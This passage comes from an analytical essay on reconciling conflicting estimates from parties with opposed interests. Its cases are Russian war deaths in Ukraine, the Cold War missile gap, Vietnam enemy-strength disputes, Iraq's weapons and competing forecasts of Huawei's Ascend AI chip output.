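Radford and colleagues tested how much such choices mattered. They repeated the Russian or the Ukrainian reports two to five times, tried other priors on the biases, and removed civilian losses. They also held back a fifth of the reports at a time and checked whether the model could predict them. These tests are useful, but a model that predicts well what the parties publish may still be wrong about how many soldiers died.

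### How the figure compares with later counts

Two independent Russian news outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, have produced estimates that don't depend on either government's claims. Mediazona works with the BBC and volunteers to keep a list of individually confirmed Russian deaths. The list had 15,136 names for the first year, according to Meduza's *Mediazona and BBC News Russian confirm that more than 15,000 Russian servicemen* (2023). This is a minimum, because many deaths never become public.

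Mediazona's *At least 47,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine* (2023) describes how the outlets estimated the full number from Russia's public register of inheritance cases. Suppose 1,000 men of a certain age die each month in peacetime, and 500 of those deaths lead to an inheritance case. If the number of cases rises to 800, the extra 300 imply 600 extra deaths. The researchers used women's cases to allow for other causes of extra deaths, such as Covid-19. They also looked up the soldiers on their list to find how often a soldier's death leads to a case. About 60 per cent of deaths among soldiers aged 20 to 24 did. Deaths of prisoners recruited to fight led to a case about a third as often as those of regular soldiers.

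The result was about 25,000 Russian deaths by the end of 2022 and 47,000 (95 per cent interval 40,000 to 55,000) by late May 2023. Any bias in the ratio of cases to deaths would also bias the estimate, as Re: Russia's *19.07.23 War Review* (2023) pointed out.

The outlets' estimate of Russian military deaths in 2022 fell from 24,000 in Mediazona's *Russia suffers 75,000 military deaths in Ukraine war by end of 2023* (2024) to 20,000 in Meduza's *Three years of death* (2025) as they refined their work. In *War fatalities in Russia in 2022–2023 estimated via excess male mortality*, Kobak, Bessudnov and colleagues (2024) used official death statistics to estimate 20,600 deaths, give or take 1,400, which they called a lower bound.

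The model's first year ended on 23 February 2023, so a fair comparison must include nearly eight more weeks. Meduza's 2025 estimate puts Russian deaths at up to 1,500 a week at the start of 2023, and Mediazona's 2024 estimate puts them at up to 2,000. Adding those weeks at the maximum rates gives about 32,000 or 39,000 deaths for the year, depending on the estimate. The model's figure of 76,687 is roughly twice as high, and even the lower bound of its interval, 38,670, is close to the higher of these two totals.

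Part of the difference comes from who counts as Russian. The inheritance estimates leave out fighters from the occupied Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine, of whom at least 8,000 had died by May 2023, according to Re: Russia's *23.05.23 War Review* (2023). They also originally missed most soldiers whose bodies nobody had recovered. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) adds about 90,000 deaths that Russia registered late or recognised only in court, on top of 261,000 others. If the 90,000 were spread over the war like the others, some 11,000 to 14,000 would belong to the first year.

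Both additions bring the first-year total to about 50,000 to 61,000. This calculation is rough because nobody has published the late deaths by year and the 8,000 is a minimum. It suggests that the model's central figure was a quarter to a half too high, but that its wide interval contained the true total.

The model's figure of 17,223 Ukrainian deaths in the first year may have been too low. Mediazona checked a list of more than 42,000 named Ukrainian soldiers who died in the first two years, and considered it reliable. Losses on the list were highest at the beginning of the war, so at least half of those deaths, or more than 20,000, probably fell in the first year. Both errors would make the war look more favourable to Ukraine than it was. This would fit if the sources as a group leaned towards Ukraine's account, although two errors aren't enough to prove it.

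The true number of Russian deaths almost certainly lay between the two official claims, but the higher claim was over nine times the lower one. By the time Shoigu announced 5,937 deaths, Mediazona's list already had more names than that, so his figure was certainly too low. Ukraine claimed 55,510, which was more than twice the registered Russian deaths for the whole of 2022.

The geometric mean of the two claims, 18,200, was also closer to the inheritance estimates than the midpoint or the model. Those estimates put registered deaths at about 9,000 by the end of July 2022 and at 20,000 to 25,000 by December. One case is not enough to show that the geometric mean is the better rule, and counting militia deaths and the missing would reduce its advantage.

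### Agreement between counts can also mislead

In 2023, official statistics implied 24,000 excess deaths for 2022, only 4 per cent fewer than the inheritance method estimated from the register. This was good evidence that the method converted inheritance cases into deaths correctly. But neither source included a soldier until the state had registered his death, so the agreement couldn't show how many deaths were missing from both, as Mediazona acknowledged at the time.

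The estimate of 90,000 late deaths needs similar caution. It comes from applying the usual ratio to 52,000 delayed inheritance cases. A separate count of extra court petitions gives 86,500. According to Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026), both figures tend to be too high, because the usual ratio comes from soldiers whose deaths left public records and some men may be the subject of more than one petition. Meduza says the data most directly support 52,000 to 61,900.

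Analysts can also mistake a reused count for a new one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in January 2026 that up to 325,000 Russian soldiers had died. It used Mediazona's data, as Hrabchuk reported in *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine could soon hit* (2026), so its estimate is not fully independent support for Mediazona's 352,000. It did add some information, because it also used British government estimates and interviews with officials.

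### What such a model would need for AI

A model like the one Radford and colleagues used needs many repeated reports to separate bias from noise. They had 523 reports on Russian military deaths alone. A party that estimates a foreign country's AI chips may publish a figure only once or twice a year. If it has published only one figure, the analyst can't tell whether it usually exaggerates or made a mistake that time. Articles that repeat somebody else's estimate don't count as further reports.

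Reports on several related quantities would also help. Wafer production, finished chips, memory supplies and the electricity used by data centres should rise and fall together to some extent, as losses of tanks and soldiers do. A party with a strong interest in the chip count may have no reason to distort the electricity figures. But the analyst would have to allow for changes in these relationships, because a country can stockpile memory or import chips.

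Most importantly, the analyst needs cases in which the truth later became known. Suppose the chip seller had once estimated a year's output at 300,000 chips, and audited accounts later showed that it was 200,000. The seller's multiplier was then 1.5. Dividing its present estimate of 800,000 by 1.5 gives about 533,000, so the rival government's estimate of 200,000 implies a multiplier of about 0.4. Once one party's multiplier is known, the analyst can calculate the others', which is impossible from unchecked reports alone, however many there are.

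A single past case is weak evidence of how much a seller exaggerates, because part of the error may have been noise. The seller's interest may also have changed since, or it may have raised its estimates to offset the discount it expects others to apply. Several recent cases would be much better, preferably from periods when the seller had the same reasons to exaggerate as it does now.

Open-weight models regularly provide cases where the true value is known for test scores, but not for chips. Without such cases for chips, the model for combining estimates would give roughly a weighted geometric mean of the published estimates, and the width of its interval would depend mostly on how much the analyst expected the parties to distort them.

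## How did such ranges do in past arms estimates?

A few past arms estimates are close to the test an analyst of AI would want, because parties with opposed interests estimated the same quantity and the answer came out later. The best-documented case is the "missile gap". Between 1959 and 1961, American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had ready to fire at the United States. They gave their views in National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments in which any agency that disagreed with the agreed view could add a footnote with its own numbers.

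The agencies' interests were fairly clear. The Air Force wanted money for a huge fleet of bombers and missiles, and a high estimate of Soviet forces was its best argument. The Army and Navy competed for the same budget, so they gained from a low estimate. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) bought no weapons, but its analysts were eager for a bigger part in military estimates, which the armed services had kept to themselves.

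### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit that October. The table compares what the agencies then estimated with the number of launchers later known to exist.

| Estimate issued | For | CIA or agreed view | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later known | Did the range contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
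| February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 4 | No, too high |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 4 | No, too high |
| February 1960 | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | As agreed | 38 | No, too high |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | As agreed | 91 | No, too high |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 | No, too high |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 | No, too high |
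| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "No more than a few" | 4 | Yes, at the low edge |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 100–200 | 300 | 50–100 | 38 | No, too high |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 | No, too high |
| September 1961 | mid-1961 | 10–25 | 50 | As agreed | 4 | No, too high |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | As agreed | 91 | Yes, near the low edge |

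The February 1960 figures are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The August 1960 figures are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and, for mid-1961, in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The two later sets are in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The true numbers come from a once-classified history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In a chapter of the same volume, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy estimated 50 for mid-1961 in February 1960, but the February document gives their estimate as 140. They lowered it to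 50 only in August.

For mid-1960 the agencies agreed on 35, almost nine times the true number. Three of the four ranges for mid-1961 were entirely above the true number, and the fourth contained it only because the Army and Navy wrote "no more than a few". Both ranges for mid-1962 were also too high, as were the first three of the four for mid-1963. The last range for mid-1963 contained the true number.

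### Why opposed agencies all erred upwards

By August 1960, the agencies' estimates of how many launchers the Soviets would have the following summer differed in the order their budgets would predict. The Army and Navy estimated 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. An analyst who had judged beforehand which way each agency would lean would have got that order right. But the Soviets had four launchers, so even the lowest estimate was more than twelve times the actual number, and the highest was fifty times.

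The agencies all believed that a large deployment was under way. Kaplan traces part of this belief to an earlier scare over bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers at a Moscow air show, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. By the following year the agencies were predicting 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs and found that the factory was making the planes in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but in late 1957 they predicted 500 ICBMs instead. In Kaplan's account, Air Force Intelligence had essentially kept the number and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs".

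The February 1960 range of 140 to 200 missiles also rested on a shared premise. According to Parkinson and Potter, its low end was the output of one missile factory and its high end the output of two. No agency allowed for the Soviets having chosen to deploy hardly any missiles of this type, as they had. Their first ICBM flew well, but it was enormous, and its fuel had to stay so cold that crews couldn't leave it in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

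The agencies' evidence against a large deployment consisted of things they had failed to find. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a substantial programme would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left some trace. The parties reacted to the search largely in line with their interests. The Army and Navy cut their estimate for mid-1961 from 140 to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200 and argued that the search had missed critical evidence. The Army's intelligence chief complained that colleagues who dismissed negative evidence were bound to overestimate.

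Most of the estimators dismissed the lack of firm evidence of Soviet missiles. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the agency in 1968, wrote in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) that they had not taken it to mean there were no missiles. This was partly excusable, because they could watch only a small part of a vast and secretive country. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, admitted in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

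The Soviet government was exaggerating too, so its claims could not serve as a check on the Air Force's. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim that June. Khrushchev wanted to frighten Washington and the Air Force wanted to alarm Congress, so both gained from a high number. An analyst who paired them because they were Cold War enemies would have had no lower bound.

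Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, the contractor that made the American Atlas missile and stood to sell more of them if the Soviet force was large. In August 1958 he told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency was missing Soviet tests. It had counted six ICBM firings, but in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for use. Lanphier was right that six tests didn't fit a forecast of hundreds of missiles, and he concluded that the test count was wrong rather than the forecast. A committee that looked into his claim found nothing to support it, and suspected that his Air Force sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles along with the ICBMs.

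Some readers never saw the whole range either. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and then got its numbers only from the Air Force. Its strategists tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that other agencies were predicting 50.

### What satellite photography changed

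American U-2 spy planes had photographed the main test ranges but little of the territory where missiles might be deployed, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. That August, a satellite in the Corona programme returned more usable film of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were coarse, and the agencies settled little until the following summer. Over three months they identified three ICBM complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected sites.

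By September 1961 the agencies judged that photographs gave them good coverage of more than half of the area where deployment was most likely. A large force would have been hard to hide, so its absence from the photographs was evidence that it did not exist. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies cut their estimate of current strength from 50–100 launchers to 10–25, and even that later proved somewhat high.

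They also began to build their forecasts from things they could count. The complex at Yur'ya, whose construction was the most advanced, had eight launchers and would take more than two years to finish, so anything ready by mid-1963 had to be under way already or start very soon. For the high end of their forecast, the agencies assumed 25 existing launchers, eight complexes under construction and four more about to begin:

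25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

For the low end, they assumed ten launchers, six complexes and two more to come, which gives 74. They rounded the low and high ends to 75 and 125, and the Soviets turned out to have 91. The width of this range came from a stated allowance for undiscovered sites, not from a difference between two agencies' interests.

The Air Force also lowered its estimate, from at least 120 launchers in mid-1961 to about 50, but it still didn't accept the new figure, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. That inference fails if the other side is bluffing, as Khrushchev was.

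### Wohlstetter's case that later forecasts ran too low

After the missile gap turned out not to exist, many critics of defence spending came to believe that American officials always exaggerated Soviet strength. Albert Wohlstetter disputed this. As a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, he had warned that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) compared the forecasts of the 1960s with what the Soviets eventually built.

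Wohlstetter took his forecasts from the annual budget presentations that two secretaries of defence had made to Congress. The presentations contained 51 predictions about deployments that the Soviets had not yet visibly started, as he explained in a sequel (Wohlstetter, 1974). By his count, the Soviet force ended up above even the high end of the predicted range in about four cases out of five.

Satellites could not have prevented these errors. A photograph of a half-built silo gives a year or two of warning, but a five-year forecast depends on decisions the other government may not have made yet. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said publicly that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race. By 1972, when the two countries first agreed to limit such weapons, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction, and the United States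 had 1,054. Forecasters embarrassed by the overestimates behind the missile gap may also have become too inclined to estimate low, although that can't be proved from the numbers alone.

The best-known reply to Wohlstetter came in 1975 from Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, who compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill. He argued that each kept building weapons in imitation of the other, and that the United States should try restraint and see whether the Soviets matched it. His argument concerns what drives an arms competition, so it could be right even if every forecast in Wohlstetter's sample was too low. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes Wohlstetter as setting out to undermine the 1972 agreement and the wider policy of détente. Wohlstetter did have a cause, as does the association, which campaigns for arms control, but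 this doesn't change how the forecasts compare with deployments.

Wohlstetter's sample is a more serious limitation. It begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. The 51 predictions also aren't independent, because a secretary who misjudged Soviet plans one year would probably repeat the mistake the next. The study is good evidence that official ranges can be far too narrow, but because each range came from a single office, it doesn't directly test whether adding an opposed party would have fixed them.

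Correcting current estimates for the bias found in past ones is risky. An analyst who learned from the missile gap that American forecasts run high, and lowered them all for the rest of the decade, would have made most of them less accurate.

### Who counted as the enemy in Vietnam?

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam and the CIA disagreed about the size of the communist forces there. The command wanted a low number, because its strategy was to wear the enemy down and it was telling the public that this was working. CIA analysts, especially Sam Adams, thought captured documents pointed to a much larger force. In May the agency estimated that the whole communist military and political organisation had around 500,000 people, while the command's total was about 300,000.

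Much of the argument was over the self-defence militias. These were part-time, poorly armed villagers, including women, old people and teenagers, who seldom left home. The command said they had no offensive value. The CIA answered that they laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers. Leaving the militias out is reasonable for a commander preparing for the next big attack, but probably not for a government asking how long the war might last.

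The final estimate, issued in November, gave a military force of 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political cadres separately and gave no current number for the militias, which earlier evidence had put at roughly 120,000 to 150,000. Together, these two groups account for 195,000 to 235,000 of the gap between the new military total and the CIA's 500,000. On these rough figures, definitions explain between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the gap. Disagreement about how many people belonged in each category explains the rest, at most about 80,000.

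The dispute was less innocent than that calculation suggests, because the command's interests influenced its choice of definition. The command had counted the militias for years, and it moved to drop them when better evidence was likely to raise the total. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the command's deputy commander, cabled that including them would produce a total of 420,000 to 431,000, compared with the 299,000 the command had been giving reporters. He feared that the press would draw an "erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He also argued that the militias were no real military threat, and he may well have believed it. But it's hard to imagine the command changing its categories if the new militia count had been lower.

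Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, reviewed the dispute in the agency's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, and concluded that a calculated understatement of enemy strength helped leave American leaders unprepared for the Tet offensive of January 1968. Adams went further in a 1975 magazine article, which the historian Edwin Moïse summarises as accusing officials, especially in the military command, of deliberately underestimating the enemy. General William Westmoreland, the former commander, sued the television network CBS for broadcasting a similar accusation. The parties settled in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict, but the trial made a great many documents public.

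No later count has settled who was right about the total. Even a perfect census would have depended on whether a sixteen-year-old who planted mines at weekends counted as a soldier. The range from 248,000 to 500,000 therefore can't be judged right or wrong, and an analyst could have learned more by asking both sides for a figure for each category.

### Iraq's denial

Before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Iraqi government was itself one of the parties making claims about its weapons. In December 2002 it declared to the United Nations that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, American agencies had concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it had probably stocked at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500.

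After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to find the weapons, reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that it had found no sign that Iraq had resumed production. The group found only a small number of old chemical shells. On the main question, Iraq's denial was far closer to the truth than the American estimate, although its declaration had gaps and it was building missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

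Readers had good reasons to discount Iraq's denial that it still had such weapons. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. It had destroyed many of its weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. Inspectors had also discovered in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence had thought.

Iraq's denial was not evidence either way, since Iraq would have made it whether or not it had weapons. A reader who was 80 per cent sure that the weapons existed should still have been 80 per cent sure after the denial, but many people treated it as another sign of guilt.

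The inspections were better evidence. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpile. If they had an even chance of finding a stockpile that existed, the same reader should have lowered the probability of one from 80 per cent to 67 per cent, and lowered it further as the search continued. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had instead tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi deception. The agencies had made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, though with more excuse, since in 1960 they had no inspectors on the ground.

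A range from Iraq's claim of zero to the American upper estimate of 500 tonnes contains the truth at its bottom edge, while the American range of 100 to 500 tonnes misses it. But bracketing would not have helped much, because a lower bound of zero would have been just as safe without Iraq's denial. The Survey Group also found that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, had wanted Iran to keep suspecting that he had such weapons, which made it harder to convince Washington that he didn't.

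### How much can a handful of cases prove?

These cases can't show how often such ranges contain the true value. The eleven rows on Soviet missiles mostly repeat one mistake about one programme, so it's fairer to count them as a single miss. Wohlstetter's forecasts don't count because they didn't come from opposed parties, and the Vietnam dispute doesn't count because it has no agreed answer. Iraq and the official claims about Russian deaths in Ukraine are both hits, which makes two hits in three cases. Even if the three had been drawn at random, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9 to 99 per cent.

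These cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the missile gap and Iraq because the estimates failed and the failures had consequences, while cases in which rival agencies correctly bracketed some dull quantity probably sit unread in archives. Researchers can also check an estimate only if the facts become known, which took satellites for the Soviet launchers and an invasion for Iraq. Any programme that stays hidden is missing from the record, and ranges may do worst in those cases.

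The missile gap shows that a shared error can outweigh opposed interests among real rivals. The cases also give no general rule for choosing a figure within a range. The lowest figure was the best one for Soviet missiles in 1961 and for Iraq, but for the Soviet build-up later in the 1960s the highest was usually closest, and even that was often too low.

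## What do the competing estimates of China's AI chips show?

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and no later evidence has settled the number the way satellites settled the number of Soviet launchers. Published figures for 2025 run from 200,000 to more than 800,000, and forecasts for 2026 run from about 250,000 to "a few million". The numbers differ partly because the sources disagree and partly because they count different things.

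Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Its main models in 2025 were the 910B, which has one large logic die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating), and the 910C, which has two. The Ascend 950 series followed in 2026.

### What the figures for 2025 counted

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that China could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. This was a limit on production capacity, so actual shipments could be lower. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave about the same number that month, but apparently for advanced chips "such as those used in AI training or smartphones", according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The number can't be right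 if it includes smartphone chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones.

TrendForce reported Lutnick's number alongside a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei would deliver over 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs during the year. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, summarised a February *Financial Times* report of a smaller plan, for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 other Ascends. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 2025 shipments at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They thought 200,000 was "significantly off the mark".

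Bloomberg's sources, in a report carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gave a figure of about 300,000 that covered only the 910C, though it seemed to contradict SemiAnalysis's estimate from the same month. The sources also said that Huawei would use up to 1 million dies in 2025 across the whole Ascend line. Each 910C uses two dies, so 300,000 of them take 600,000. That leaves up to 400,000 for single-die 910Bs, so the total could be as high as 700,000 chips. For 2026, the sources expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 units of a new four-die chip, which together need 1.6 million dies, the same total they gave.

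Chips also differ in speed, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same rated calculations per second. The totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every AI chip that China can use, imply that a 910C equals about 0.77 H100s and a 910B about 0.34. The table assumes that the "other Ascends" are 910Bs.

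| Source of the 2025 figure | What it covers | All Ascends | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Maximum capacity | At most 200,000 | At most 154,000 |
| *Financial Times* sources | Company plan | 400,000 | 178,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | Company plan, including dies in stock | Up to 700,000 | Up to 365,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Shipments | 805,000 | 552,000 |

Counting all Ascend chips shrinks the gap between the estimates from Bloomberg's sources and SemiAnalysis from a factor of 2.7 to about 15 per cent. The gap in computing power is still about 50 per cent, because SemiAnalysis's estimate includes more than twice as many 910Cs. The Commerce Department's figure is still a quarter of SemiAnalysis's.

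*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, misstates the range of public estimates. McGuire used 800,000 chips in 2025 as a deliberately aggressive case and called it "double the highest public estimates". But the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported more than 800,000, and SemiAnalysis had made 805,000 its central estimate. McGuire also gave SemiAnalysis's figure for finished chips in 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000, probably because he mistook its 2026 forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 for a 2025 figure. His main conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even 800,000 Ascend chips would supply only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

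### Chips built from foreign dies

Some of the remaining gap may depend on whether a chip whose main parts were made abroad counts as Chinese. The research firm TechInsights took the 910C apart and found that Taiwan's TSMC had made the logic dies and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix had made the memory. The House Select Committee on China cited this teardown in its letter about the H200. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, thought it far from clear that China could make the 910C on its own in large numbers, "or even at all".

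Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. The Ascend chips they count for 2024 and 2025 would have needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, or up to 2.8 million if a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into a finished chip. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied all of those chips. If Kessler meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, his estimate of at most 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 could both be correct.

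SemiAnalysis would not accept that reconciliation. It expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would be stored until memory was available. A teardown can't resolve this disagreement, because it shows who made the parts of the chips that were opened, and a few chips are weak evidence of what share of several hundred thousand came from the same factory.

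McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies. He points out that Huawei's new 950 is less powerful on paper than its predecessor, the 910C, which could mean that SMIC struggles to make the older design. Epoch AI's milder explanation is that Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres because smaller dies are easier to make without defects.

SMIC's performance in 2026 is a better test of what China can make alone. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reported that SMIC's newest process could make a phone processor but predicted poor yields for large AI chips. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 units of one AI chip, the 950PR, on that process. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter.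 TechInsights could be right about yields but wrong about output if Huawei is willing to discard many defective chips.

### How to build an output estimate

Analysts multiply their way to a total. A chip factory prints many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Some of the dies work, and the share that do is called the yield. The factory's customer then packages the working dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly enough to keep them busy. For the 910C, which needs two dies and eight memory stacks,

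finished chips = (the smaller of working dies ÷ 2 and memory stacks ÷ 8) × share that survive packaging

The table uses one set of assumptions for 2026. SemiAnalysis conservatively expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month that year, and the example assigns a third of them to Ascend. The usual formula gives about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres per wafer, compared with 106 by area alone, because it allows for the space that rectangular dies waste at the wafer's round edge. The yield is the "nearly 40 per cent" that the *Financial Times* reported, and the packaging figure is one that Epoch AI uses.

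| Step | Assumption | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 a month | 240,000 wafers |
| Dies printed | 80 per wafer | 19.2 million dies |
| Working dies | 40% yield | 7.7 million dies |
| Chips the dies allow | 2 dies each | 3.8 million chips |
| Chips the memory allows | 2 million stacks, 8 each | 250,000 chips |
| Finished chips | 80% survive packaging | 200,000 chips |

The 2 million stacks are SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 production by CXMT, China's main memory maker. With so little memory, the first four rows hardly affect the answer. If the yield fell to 20 per cent, there would still be enough dies for 1.9 million chips, but only enough memory for 200,000. Doubling the number of memory stacks would double the answer.

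Much of the public argument has nevertheless been about yield, and the reported numbers are poor. A Korean report in effect put the 910B's yield at 20 per cent, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that automatic translations gave the report different meanings. Four out of five chips might have been useless or only flawed, in which case Huawei could disable the damaged parts and still sell the chips.

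Yield also depends heavily on die size. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

yield = *e*^(−*AD*)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18 per cent for a 910C die and 35 per cent for a smaller 950 die. A wafer would then contain about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies. If dies are the bottleneck, an analyst who applies a yield reported for phone chips to AI chips will overestimate output several times over.

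### Why forecasts for 2026 differ tenfold

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 if it had to rely on Chinese memory, and estimated that it could make more than 5 million if it had memory for every available die. Three months later, White House officials concluded that Huawei "would be capable" of making a few million 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The officials' method isn't public, but counting dies and ignoring memory gives roughly the same figure, so a single model can produce both ends of the range.

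Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which it builds up from the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Memory source | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms already make in volume | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

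Epoch AI's model includes 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, which is close to SemiAnalysis's entire forecast, although the model's 950DT needs only three-quarters as much memory as a 910C. Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the other rows. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and left out smuggling. It also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around that memory, for the part of a model's work that needs a lot of calculation and moves relatively little data.

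Epoch AI finds some support for its forecast in a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also share inputs. Both start from a stockpile of about 13 million foreign memory stacks, and Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer capacity from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis miscounted the stockpile, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, and it calls that estimate highly speculative.

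The next table converts the 2026 forecasts to H100-equivalents. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The table uses 2.5 H100s per B300, which is ChinaTalk's figure for the closely related B200, and two or three million for "a few million."

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascends | H100-equivalents |
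|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese memory only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| Institute for Progress | Not given | 155,000–400,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 700,000 | 500,000–600,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| White House officials | "A few million" | 1.5–2.3 million |

Converting the figures to a common basis helps less here than it did for 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure depends on a condition that Huawei has at least partly escaped, and the White House figure describes what Huawei could do rather than predicting what it would do. Even without those two, the forecasts range from 155,000 to 880,000, a nearly sixfold difference. The order of the figures broadly fits their sources' interests, since Patel and colleagues and McGuire argue for export controls, while the officials who gave the highest figure were about to loosen them.

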